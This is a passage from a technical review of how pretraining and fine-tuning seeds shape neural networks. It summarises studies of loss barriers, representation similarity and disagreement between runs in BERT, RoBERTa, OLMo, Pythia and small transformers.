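| Block 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.0004 |
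| Block 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The low scores in the last column are surprising because researchers designed CKA to recognise matching layers in separately trained networks. I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

The fine-tuned networks become less similar towards the output, where features are more specific to the task. But at every depth they resemble each other more than they resemble the pretrained network, so their similarity comes partly from fine-tuning changing them in similar ways, and not only from their shared starting weights.

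Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also end closer together in weight space. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks ended 178 units apart, and two networks trained from scratch ended 822 apart. A fine-tuned network was about 157 units from the pretrained weights. If two runs had moved in unrelated directions, which would be nearly perpendicular, they would have ended about 157 × √2 = 222 units apart. The measured 178 corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, so the runs moved partly in a common direction. However, networks with nearby weights can still have very different features. On the chest X-rays, the networks trained from scratch did, though they were only 255 units apart, compared with 200 for the fine-tuned networks.

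Neyshabur and colleagues also counted the images that only one network in a pair classified correctly. There were fewer of these when both networks were fine-tuned than when one was fine-tuned and the other was trained from scratch.

To measure how much of the benefit of pretraining came from reused features, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from features such as edges and object parts. On sketches it did not shrink steadily. Pretrained networks still learned faster than networks trained from scratch even when the blocks were single pixels, so some of what the runs share is cruder than features. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute it to the low-level statistics of images.

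A network can be a good starting point for fine-tuning before pretraining finishes. ImageNet accuracy jumped at two points during pretraining when the learning rate dropped, but fine-tuning from just before a jump worked about as well as from just after it. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that pretraining enters its final basin partway through, and that fine-tuning then stays there. If so, the basin may depend on accidents of the pretraining run, and another run might end in a different one. Repeatedly fine-tuning a single checkpoint can't reveal this.

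### Where BERT's fine-tuning runs split

Results for language models were less consistent. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and data. The random seed determined only the order of the examples and the starting values of the classifier head, a small new layer that turns BERT's features into an answer.

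The researchers grouped the models by the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between each pair. This gave two clusters, the smaller containing 12 models. By the formula used earlier for spread, two random runs would land in different clusters with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 21 percent.

The clusters averaged 84.4 and 83.9 percent accuracy on familiar sentences, but they differed much more on sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely only on shared words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The cat scared the dog", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, models in the larger cluster were right 30.1 percent of the time and those in the smaller one 9.6 percent. Further tests suggested that models in the larger cluster made some use of grammatical structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of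 words.

The larger cluster is better only by comparison, since a model that got seven out of ten trick pairs wrong has not learned what the developers wanted. Its models also behaved differently from one another despite sharing a basin, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Whether models in the same basin at least share a mechanism is a separate question.

Fine-tuning for longer probably would not have merged the clusters. Juneja and colleagues followed models through training on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but those near the smaller cluster's centre became more firmly separated from it. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 runs was separate from the others, and it did better than they did on unfamiliar sentences.

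The new classifier head may cause part of the split. Its weights start out random, so the earliest updates to BERT's own weights depend partly on that randomness. Juneja and colleagues tried training the head alone before training the whole network. With the rest of the network frozen, the head's loss is bowl-shaped, so every run should settle in about the same place. This greatly reduced the barriers, although one slight outlier remained. Runs that share pretrained weights can therefore still differ in where they effectively start, and training the head first can remove much of that difference.

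The study also included fine-tuned RoBERTa models. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. Its runs did much better on the word-overlap test and did not form clear clusters, so RoBERTa lacked BERT's particular split. But the barriers between its runs were about as large as those between BERT's, so the study does not show that longer pretraining merged the basins into one. Many runs could have ended in basins of their own, which would mean that fine-tuning could reach more basins than BERT's two.

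### Perturbing one of two identical runs

In these experiments, a new seed changes the training data order at every step, so it is hard to tell whether runs diverge because this noise keeps pushing them apart or because training amplifies small differences. To separate the two, Kwok and colleagues trained a network up to a chosen point, made a copy, and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both on identical batches in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed. Without the change to the weights, the two networks would have ended up identical.

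Some changes were in random directions, and others were in the direction of one extra training step. The size of each change is expressed as a fraction of the size of the network's weights at random initialisation.

Networks that started from random weights were extremely sensitive to small changes at the start of training. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, altering a single initial weight by less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware was enough to produce a barrier at the end. Reordering the units to match did not remove the barriers. The same changes had much less effect once 0.5 percent of training had passed. Using a wider, shallower network or raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning made training more stable, but neither change eliminated the barriers.

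Pretrained networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. A change of 1 percent at the start of fine-tuning left a barrier of 0.00. When they started instead from a checkpoint taken in the first 0.25 percent of pretraining, fine-tuning was about as unstable as ordinary training.

The weights still moved apart. The two copies finished 39.4 units apart after a change of 0.001 percent and 40.4 units apart after a change a thousand times larger, so the final distance barely depended on the size of the change. Pretraining determined which basin a run ended in, but not where in that basin it stopped.

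More pretraining did not reliably make fine-tuning language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, fine-tuning from the last checkpoint was the least stable, with the largest barriers. On one of these tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question, the last checkpoint also gave the highest accuracy, 91 percent compared with 84 percent from the earliest.

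Barriers were also higher when OLMo-1B, an open language model with about one billion weights, was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems from later checkpoints. The checkpoints compared were at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. In an image transformer that had received an extra round of training on ImageNet, the barriers were about ten times larger than in a version without it.

These fine-tuning results are averages over only two runs, and barriers measure the loss between models rather than disagreement in their answers. The results are still enough to refute any general rule that more pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent.

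### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

A possible reason comes from work on a different problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B to follow instructions, starting from several pretraining checkpoints. The pretrained model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but the model fine-tuned from that checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on a set of science questions, than the one fine-tuned from 2.3 trillion. The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

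In smaller models, they found that a change of fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted, whether the change came from random noise or from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They call this *progressive sensitivity*.

Their theory explains it with a two-layer linear network that learns strong features first and weak ones later. Suppose we add random noise with variance γ² to every weight, and the network has d inputs and d outputs. Learning a feature of strength s then has two effects on the loss:

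benefit = s², cost = 2dγ²s

The penalty arises because the weights that encode the feature also multiply the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the penalty for a feature of strength s is 0.5s. A feature of strength 2 brings a benefit of 4 and a penalty of 1, but a feature of strength 0.2 brings a benefit of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.1. The weak feature therefore improves the undisturbed network but makes the disturbed one worse. Long pretraining keeps adding weak features like this.

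The effect on agreement between runs is less direct, because Springer and colleagues measured lost performance and not disagreement. A standard approximation connects the two. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the loss that fine-tuning adds on the original pretraining text as roughly

added loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

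If a model already predicts its data well, almost the same expression gives the KL divergence between two nearby models, with the distance between them replacing the distance moved. So if longer pretraining raises the curvature, two fine-tuned models the same distance apart should disagree more about ordinary text. There need not be a barrier between them, because even a steep bowl has no barrier inside it. Progressive sensitivity could therefore make fine-tuned models differ more without creating new basins, so the barriers in OLMo-1B need some further explanation.

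Token count may not be what makes models fragile under fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle in a region of higher curvature. Watts and colleagues obtained less fragile models by shortening this phase, by using a higher peak learning rate, or by training explicitly for low curvature. They applied the last method to a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. After a further 50 billion tokens of this training, the model lost 31 percent less of its earlier abilities during later mathematics training than it did with the usual recipe. Fine-tuning can therefore disturb one model more than another even when both have seen the same number of tokens.

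The fine-tuning learning rate also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each and compared runs that had reached the same fine-tuning loss. Runs with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal features had rotated further from the pretrained ones. The distance the features moved grew in proportion to step size, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly.

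As a toy example, suppose a step of size a shifts the features by a and lowers the loss by a − a²/2. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. For each unit of loss removed, the larger step shifts the features about 1.9 times as far. So the claim that fine-tuning moves a model only a short way is more accurate for some settings than others. Two laboratories that fine-tune the same weights at different learning rates could get different models, even if neither sees much variation between seeds.

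Other evidence suggests that pretrained models become *more* robust with size and training. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of language models and tracked their benchmark scores. In larger models, the scores stayed almost constant up to some amount of noise and then collapsed. This stable region was hard to see in a model with 0.5 billion weights, grew with model size, and widened gradually during pretraining. (Chen and colleagues call it a basin, though it surrounds a single model and does not tell us whether separate runs are connected.)

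The widening of the stable region during pretraining seems to contradict Springer and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since a benchmark answer can remain correct while the probability the model assigns to it falls, and Chen and colleagues report no flat region for scores based on probabilities. The direction of the change also matters, because a small move in the *worst* direction destroyed every ability Chen and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions fell somewhere between the worst direction and a random one. A large stable region under random noise is therefore only partial evidence that fine-tuning runs will stay in the same region.

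### Agreement on individual answers

Comparing models' answers is more direct than measuring barriers or curvature. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks and checked how often two runs gave the same answer. Agreement ranged from about 98 percent on classifying the sentiment of film reviews to about 68 percent on COPA, a small test of cause and effect.

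The table covers six of the tasks. The last column, which I calculated from the average accuracy, shows how often two runs would disagree if their mistakes were independent.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Runs disagreed | If mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 92.0 | 0.07 | 4.0 percent | 14.7 percent |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 94.5 | 0.16 | 3.2 percent | 10.3 percent |
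| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 85.1 | 0.24 | 5.2 percent | 25.4 percent |
| Same sense of a word? (WiC) | 68.4 | 2.83 | 20.9 percent | 43.2 percent |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 73.2 | 12.83 | 32.4 percent | 39.2 percent |
| Does one sentence imply the other? (RTE) | 69.6 | 18.22 | 28.2 percent | 42.3 percent |

On the first three tasks, the runs shared most of their mistakes, as Neyshabur and colleagues' image classifiers did. Any models would share some mistakes, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues did not train RoBERTa from scratch for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the overlap comes from pretraining.

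The low agreement on RTE probably comes from runs that failed to learn. If three runs scored 85 percent and two scored 50 percent, which is chance level, the average would be 71 and the standard deviation 17, close to the measured values. Zhou and colleagues also ran RTE as part of another benchmark collection, where average accuracy was 84.0 percent. COPA may have had failed runs too. The seed can cause a run to fail, but a developer would notice the failure and discard the model, so failed runs are not evidence of several solutions that all look good in training.

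On WiC, changing the seed moved accuracy by less than three points, yet two runs disagreed on a fifth of the questions. All these questions came from the same sources as the training data, so they don't measure agreement on unfamiliar inputs.

Across tasks, agreement tended to be higher when the training set was larger, but the correlation was only 0.41. When fine-tuning data are scarce, the result must depend more on pretraining and chance.

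### Whether stopping early leaves fine-tuning open

Kirk's argument from 2023 puts much of this evidence to a specific use. He reasoned that the largest language models would be *more* path-dependent in fine-tuning than some smaller ones:

1. Fine-tuned models that are linearly connected tend to generalise in similar ways.
2. BERT's fine-tuned models are often disconnected, while those of RoBERTa and T5, another language model from Google, are connected.
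3. The main difference is that RoBERTa and T5 had much longer pretraining and came closer to convergence.
4. The largest models of 2023 had made a single pass through their data and were far from convergence, so they resembled BERT.
5. Fine-tuning them would therefore give different mechanisms, and different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, from run to run.

Kirk called this speculative and said experiments could test it. The first step depends on what a shared basin implies about mechanisms, but the others can be checked against the results above.

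The second step overstates the contrast. RoBERTa's runs had barriers about as large as BERT's, but unlike BERT's, they did not split into two groups. Zhou and colleagues' results on WiC also show that RoBERTa's runs can differ substantially in their answers. Kirk did have other support. In one set of experiments, later checkpoints of a RoBERTa model were more likely to give connected results, though each experiment used only one pair of models. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned RoBERTa models also works well, which is hard to explain if large barriers always separate them.

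The third step infers a cause by comparing models that differ in several ways, including their data and training objective. Comparing checkpoints of one model is a cleaner test, and the results are mixed. With more pretraining, Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers became more stable, as Kirk would predict, but OLMo-1B became less stable, as did MultiBERT on two tasks. Of these, OLMo-1B is the closest to the models Kirk had in mind because it was trained on trillions of tokens to predict the next one.

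In the fourth step, the number of passes through the data is a poor measure of how close a model is to convergence. One pass through a very large dataset can involve far more training than MultiBERT's roughly 100 passes through its own data. Tokens per weight is a better but still rough measure. A well-known 2022 estimate was that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight. Developers have gone far beyond that, as Springer and colleagues' figures show.

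| Model | Pretraining tokens | Approximate tokens per weight | Did longer pretraining harm the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1.8 trillion | 260 | Not tested |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 3 trillion | 430 | Not observed |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | Not tested |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 trillion | 3,000 | Yes, beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |

These models are small, and developers often train small models for longer relative to their size because they are cheaper to run. But the premise that pretraining stopped far from convergence is much weaker for models like Llama 3. By Kirk's reasoning, fine-tuning runs from such models should be more consistent than runs from the models he was writing about. He expected this, and suggested that the first LLaMA models might be more consistent than GPT-3.

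The results on OLMo-1B were the opposite. Later checkpoints gave larger barriers, and fine-tuning from the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens gave a worse model than fine-tuning from the one at 2.3 trillion. Kirk could therefore be right that heavily used language models remain path-dependent in fine-tuning, but the reason could be that pretraining went on too long or ended with too low a learning rate, not that it stopped too soon. If so, training closer to convergence, which he proposed to make fine-tuning more consistent, could make it less consistent unless developers also change how pretraining ends.

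## What the choice of pretraining run leaves open

When researchers fine-tune one checkpoint many times, every run inherits what that checkpoint happened to learn. Agreement between the runs may then only reflect chance differences that arose during pretraining. Suppose that one pretraining seed always leads to a model that relies on feature one, and another always leads to a model that relies on feature two. All fine-tunes of the same checkpoint would use the same feature, but which feature they used would still depend on the random pretraining seed.

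To see how much each stage leaves to chance, one has to pretrain several times and fine-tune each checkpoint several times. Let c be 1 if the final model answers a given question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

total variance of c = average variance within a checkpoint + variance between checkpoints

The variance within a checkpoint comes from the fine-tuning seed. The variance between checkpoints is the variance of their average results.

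For example, suppose half of all checkpoints lead to fine-tuned models that get a question right 90 percent of the time, and the other half lead to models that get it right 10 percent of the time. The variance within each checkpoint is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two averages, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between checkpoints is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

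The chance that two runs disagree is double the variance, by the earlier formula 2p(1 − p). Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint therefore disagree 18 percent of the time, and two fine-tunes of separately pretrained checkpoints disagree 50 percent of the time. A researcher with only one checkpoint would measure the 18 percent and could not tell that separate pretraining raises it to 50.

### Repeated pretraining at five sizes

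Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, ran this experiment with BERT. They pretrained ten models at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each one five times on MNLI, the sentence-pair task. The table gives the percentage of questions on which two models disagreed, meaning one was right and the other wrong. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

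| Size | Layers and width | Same checkpoint | Different checkpoints | Difference | Share of disagreement due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4, 256 | 7.2 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 33 percent |
| Small | 4, 512 | 7.2 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 33 percent |
| Medium | 8, 512 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 25 percent |
| Base | 12, 768 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 20 percent |
| Large | 24, 1,024 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 15 percent |

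As models grew, total disagreement fell slightly, but the stage at which it arose changed more. The part due to pretraining more than halved, and the part due to fine-tuning grew by nearly enough to replace it. Scale therefore didn't simply narrow the outcome, since fine-tunes of one checkpoint agreed less in larger models, or simply widen it, since total disagreement fell.

Whether larger models vary more than smaller ones depends on the experiment. They vary more when the fine-tuning runs at each size start from a single checkpoint, but slightly less when the models are pretrained separately. Sharing a checkpoint removes a third of the disagreement between the smallest models but only about a seventh of the disagreement between the largest.

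The larger models were also more accurate (84 percent, against 74 for the smallest), which leaves less room for disagreement. If their mistakes were independent, two of the smallest models would disagree on 38 percent of questions and two of the largest on 27 percent. The smallest models actually disagreed 28 percent as often as independent mistakes would predict, and the largest 37 percent as often. The larger models therefore disagree more relative to the number of mistakes they make. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly found that as models grow, a larger share of their remaining error depends on the seed.

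Zhong and colleagues controlled for accuracy by comparing questions that models of different sizes got right equally often. If models get a question right with probability p, the total variance is p(1 − p), so this comparison can only show how the variance divides between pretraining and fine-tuning. They repeated it on two more tasks and with a measure based on the model's confidence. Larger models generally had more variance from fine-tuning, and the largest always had less from pretraining than the second largest. Among the smaller models, which size had more variance from pretraining depended on the task and the measure, so the steady decline in the table is partly specific to MNLI.

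The variance due to pretraining is easy to overestimate because an average over five fine-tunes is still noisy. For the largest models, the noise adds about 0.0086 to the apparent variance between checkpoints. Zhong and colleagues subtracted this noise and got 0.007, less than half the uncorrected figure.

Pretraining the Base model again with a new seed changed whether the answer was right on 10.6 percent of questions, only slightly fewer than the 11.5 percent changed by replacing a Base model with a Large one. The changes from a new seed don't show up in average scores, which had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points at every size.

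### Traits that follow the checkpoint

All of those questions resembled the training data. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained the 12-layer BERT 25 times and also tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs used to detect models that rely on words that both sentences share. The table converts the paper's agreement rates into disagreement percentages.

| Test | Same checkpoint | Different checkpoints | Difference | Share due to pretraining |
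|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 15 percent |
| MNLI | 6.4 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 35 percent |
| HANS, all pairs | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 34 percent |
| HANS, pairs where the shared words mislead | 11.7 | 18.1 | 6.4 | 35 percent |

On the misleading pairs, the effect of the pretraining seed was nearly twice as large as on MNLI, and accuracy could differ by almost 20 points between checkpoints. But the effect of the fine-tuning seed grew by the same proportion, so the share due to pretraining stayed the same.

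Some traits vary more with the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers on top of each checkpoint to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how strongly the classifiers' choices correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. A correlation of 0 would mean no gender bias of this kind. Accuracy was about the same for every checkpoint (62.6 ± 1.2 percent), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

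The researchers first trained five classifiers for each checkpoint. If the checkpoint made no difference, averages of five would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, but the actual figure was 0.11. The researchers then trained 25 more classifiers for each of five checkpoints. Four of the five were closer together than they had first appeared, but one still differed, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.37 for the comparison checkpoint. BERT's weights stayed frozen while the classifiers trained, which probably makes the pretraining seed matter more than it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

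Further pretraining can weaken such a trait. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each checkpoint for 50,000 steps, on top of the original two million, using text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the range narrowed to between 0.0 and 0.4. Pretraining from scratch on the altered text gave 0.19, but the improvement over the short extra training was not statistically significant.

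The differences exist before any fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT five times and tested the checkpoints directly on StereoSet, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence. The checkpoints' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

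### 278 runs of one small transformer

The strongest evidence that the pretraining seed matters comes from an artificial task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a six-layer transformer of width 128 on statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identify cities only by number and never give coordinates, so the model has to infer each city's location. They did this 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the data order.

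They then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model must state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixes the two groups, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a band of 5 percent, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park count any score up to 0.205 as no real generalization, because models that had never seen a statement linking the two groups could score as high as 0.20. By that standard, 216 of the 278 runs failed, and only three reached 0.40. The failures were hard to spot on familiar examples, where the median run scored 0.89.

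Lower pretraining loss was only loosely associated with better generalization (a correlation of −0.41). Two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as random selection would give. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached a loss value common to all of them. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and the runs ranked in much the same order as before.

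The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed. In a sample of seven checkpoints with 14 fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 90 percent of the variance in accuracy. Those seven were chosen to cover the whole range, which inflates the figure. In a random sample of 43 checkpoints, it explained 74 percent. The fine-tuning seed mattered more for checkpoints near the threshold for success, one of which scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on that seed.

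A good result depended on the combination of starting weights and data order, not on either alone. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the runs it came from. Each combination was pretrained only once, so the results are good evidence that starting weights and data order interact, but they do not measure the interaction precisely.

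### Copying representations and copying behaviour

These results show that something in the checkpoint matters, but they don't identify it. Yang and Park hypothesized that the models' internal maps of the cities differ. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed the true coordinates into the model throughout training, and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates between cities, so the gain came from the correct geometry.

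They then tried to move the ability from one run to another. They continued pretraining a weak run on ordinary text while penalising differences between its layer-five activity and that of one of the best runs, and they kept the penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same weak run to match the strong run's next-token probabilities, which copies behaviour without constraining the representation.

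| Accuracy on the mixed test | First weak run | Second weak run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| After copying the strong run's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| After copying its representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the strong run's behaviour brought the weak runs' predictions closer to its own. The KL divergence from the strong run fell from 0.06 to 0.03 for one weak run and from 0.10 to 0.02 for the other. But copying didn't help with the new task, even when it was weighted five times as heavily. Two models can therefore make similar predictions on pretraining text and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, which seriously limits any measure of spread that uses only pretraining text.

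The copied ability was fragile, though. When Yang and Park switched the penalty off during fine-tuning, one weak run rose to 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. The copied ability also differs somewhat from the one that the range from 0.07 to 0.50 measures. In a test with 29 strong and weak runs as teachers, a teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict how much it helped the receiving run. Its score when a similar penalty slowed changes to its own representation was a better predictor. Across 274 teachers, that score had a correlation of 0.70 with the receiving run's accuracy.

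Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning reshapes the representation whether or not the task requires it. This can let a run with a poor map still fit the familiar examples, which hides the flaw in the map. With the penalty on, accuracy on familiar examples ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, whereas nearly every run had scored high without it.

Later training did not easily repair a poor map either. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statements linking the Americas to the rest of the world, then added those statements later. None of the 25 runs passed the threshold. Copying the representation of a model that had seen mixed statements from the start raised accuracy to 0.32.

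It is still unclear what makes a map good. Simple summaries of its geometry had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalization. A better predictor was whether one could read the answer to the new task directly from the model's activity before fine-tuning, but even this missed more than half of the best runs.

### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment on the ten public Pythia runs at 160 million and 410 million weights. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on sentences stating which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included the question of which country they live in. Yang and Park then tested the models on this question for the other 160 people, which required combining two facts the models had only seen separately. Guessing would score 0.05.

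After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy varied more across the larger models (0.30 to 0.54) than across the smaller ones (0.21 to 0.32). I wouldn't make much of this difference, because the figures come from one fine-tuning seed per checkpoint and only two model sizes, and the larger group includes the two runs whose loss spiked during pretraining.

Copying representations also worked here. The weakest of the smaller models rose from 0.22 to 0.40 when Yang and Park copied layer 10 of 12 from a strong run. Part of such a gain could come from the penalty itself, so they also held the model to its own original representation, which gave 0.26. At 410 million weights, copying layer 20 or 22 of 24 raised one weak model from 0.28 to 0.47–0.56 and another from 0.37 to 0.48–0.55. Copying the strong run's behaviour brought next-token agreement with it to 92–96 percent but left accuracy close to that of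 ordinary fine-tuning.

The method worked only with some settings. Copying layer 2 of the smaller model added nothing beyond the penalty, and a first attempt on layers 8 and 12 of the larger model with a stronger penalty did no better than the control. Yang and Park then moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties. The later gains are large and consistent enough that I doubt they came only from trying different settings.

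### Why the studies give such different shares

Pretraining accounted for about a seventh of the disagreement between runs in Zhong and colleagues' largest BERT models, but nearly three quarters of the variance in Yang and Park's random sample. Zhong and colleagues used familiar inputs and Yang and Park used unfamiliar ones. This explains some of the difference in absolute terms, since pretraining seeds mattered more on HANS than on MNLI, but the share due to pretraining was about 35 percent on both datasets.

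D'Amour and colleagues' results do not divide neatly by familiarity either. They fine-tuned each of their five large BERT checkpoints 20 times on MNLI. From the test statistics they report, one can estimate how much of the variance in accuracy came from pretraining:

| Test | Share due to pretraining |
|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres of text as in training | 3 percent |
| MNLI, other genres | 49 percent |
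| HANS | 16 percent |
| MNLI with spelling errors added | 55 percent |

Five checkpoints are too few for exact figures. A large share of the variation can also be a small amount if the models barely differ, as on MNLI's other genres, where all 100 models scored between 83.8 and 84.7 percent.

Zhong and colleagues also split the variance of individual answers, while Yang and Park split the variance of whole scores. This can greatly change the share of variance attributed to pretraining. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and pretraining contributes a variance of 0.007 to each answer while fine-tuning contributes 0.043, as in the largest BERT models. If a good checkpoint helps equally on every question and the effects of fine-tuning are independent from question to question, averaging over the questions leaves the 0.007 unchanged but shrinks the 0.043 to 0.000043. Pretraining then explains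 over 99 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 14 percent of the variance in the same answers taken individually.

Real tests lie somewhere in between. On MNLI, overall accuracy hardly varied, so the effects of pretraining must mostly cancel across questions as well. In the city task, every mixed question depends on how the model represents the same two groups of cities, so the quality of that representation probably affects most questions in the same direction.

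Yang and Park's result is partly due to their artificial data. They designed a fine-tuning task that needs one particular structure, and it is hard to tell from the pretraining loss whether a model has it. Natural text gives a model many overlapping cues for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so a checkpoint that lacks one cue can use others. The Pythia models were pretrained on natural text, but their test also used invented facts and a single skill.

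Size is the explanation that matters most for frontier models and the hardest to check. Yang and Park's city models have fewer than two million weights, while the BERT models range from about 11 million to 340 million. Among the BERT models, the pretraining share fell as size increased, but it was the same for the two smallest sizes, so there is no sign that it would climb steeply towards three quarters in still smaller models. The Pythia runs could have tested this directly, but the comparison across all ten checkpoints used only one fine-tuning seed per checkpoint, so it doesn't separate the two sources of variance.

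The number of pretraining runs differs too. Zhong and colleagues had ten runs at each size, and a set of ten would have about a 90 percent chance of including none like Yang and Park's best three.

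## Whether matching weights or representations mean the same solution

Yang and Park's runs had nearly equal pretraining losses but responded very differently to the same fine-tuning, so scores on familiar data are a poor test of whether two runs reached the same solution. Comparing the networks' weights or representations seems more promising. Wider networks tend to have more similar representations, and researchers can often blend their weights with little loss. This could mean that larger networks converge on one solution, but both findings have other possible explanations.

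### Representations across seeds

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They scaled every layer by the same factor, from 0.25 to 7 times the default width. To compare two networks, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions of activity in one network that best match directions in the other after a linear transformation. They compared 128 randomly chosen units at every width, because wide layers can look alike for purely statistical reasons. Wider networks had much more similar representations.

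Pairs of networks with closer representations also classified new images better. The correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from the effect of learning the task well.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found the same trend with CKA. Similarity between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as width grew, and early layers approached it at smaller widths than later layers did. However, networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. Vyas and colleagues' narrow networks also shared a bias that distinguished them from wide ones.

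The wide networks still differed from one another. Even among Morcos and colleagues' networks that generalised well, the distances in later layers stayed well above zero. In a sweep of 200 networks with one architecture, the representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate.

Very large networks can become less alike between training runs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, studied image classifiers that were very large for the amount of training data. Many consecutive layers in these networks had almost the same representation, because one dominant direction of activity passed through them nearly unchanged. This "block structure" differed between runs, while the layers outside it were often similar. Language models usually train on far more data for their size, so they may never reach this point, but the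 result shows that more capacity does not always make representations more similar.

A single dominant direction can matter this much because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. In both invented cases below, two networks share directions of activity that account for half of each network's variance, and each network also has private directions that the other lacks.

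| Shared directions | Private directions in each network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with variance 20 | 20 with variance 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 with variance 1 | 1 with variance 20 | 0.05 |

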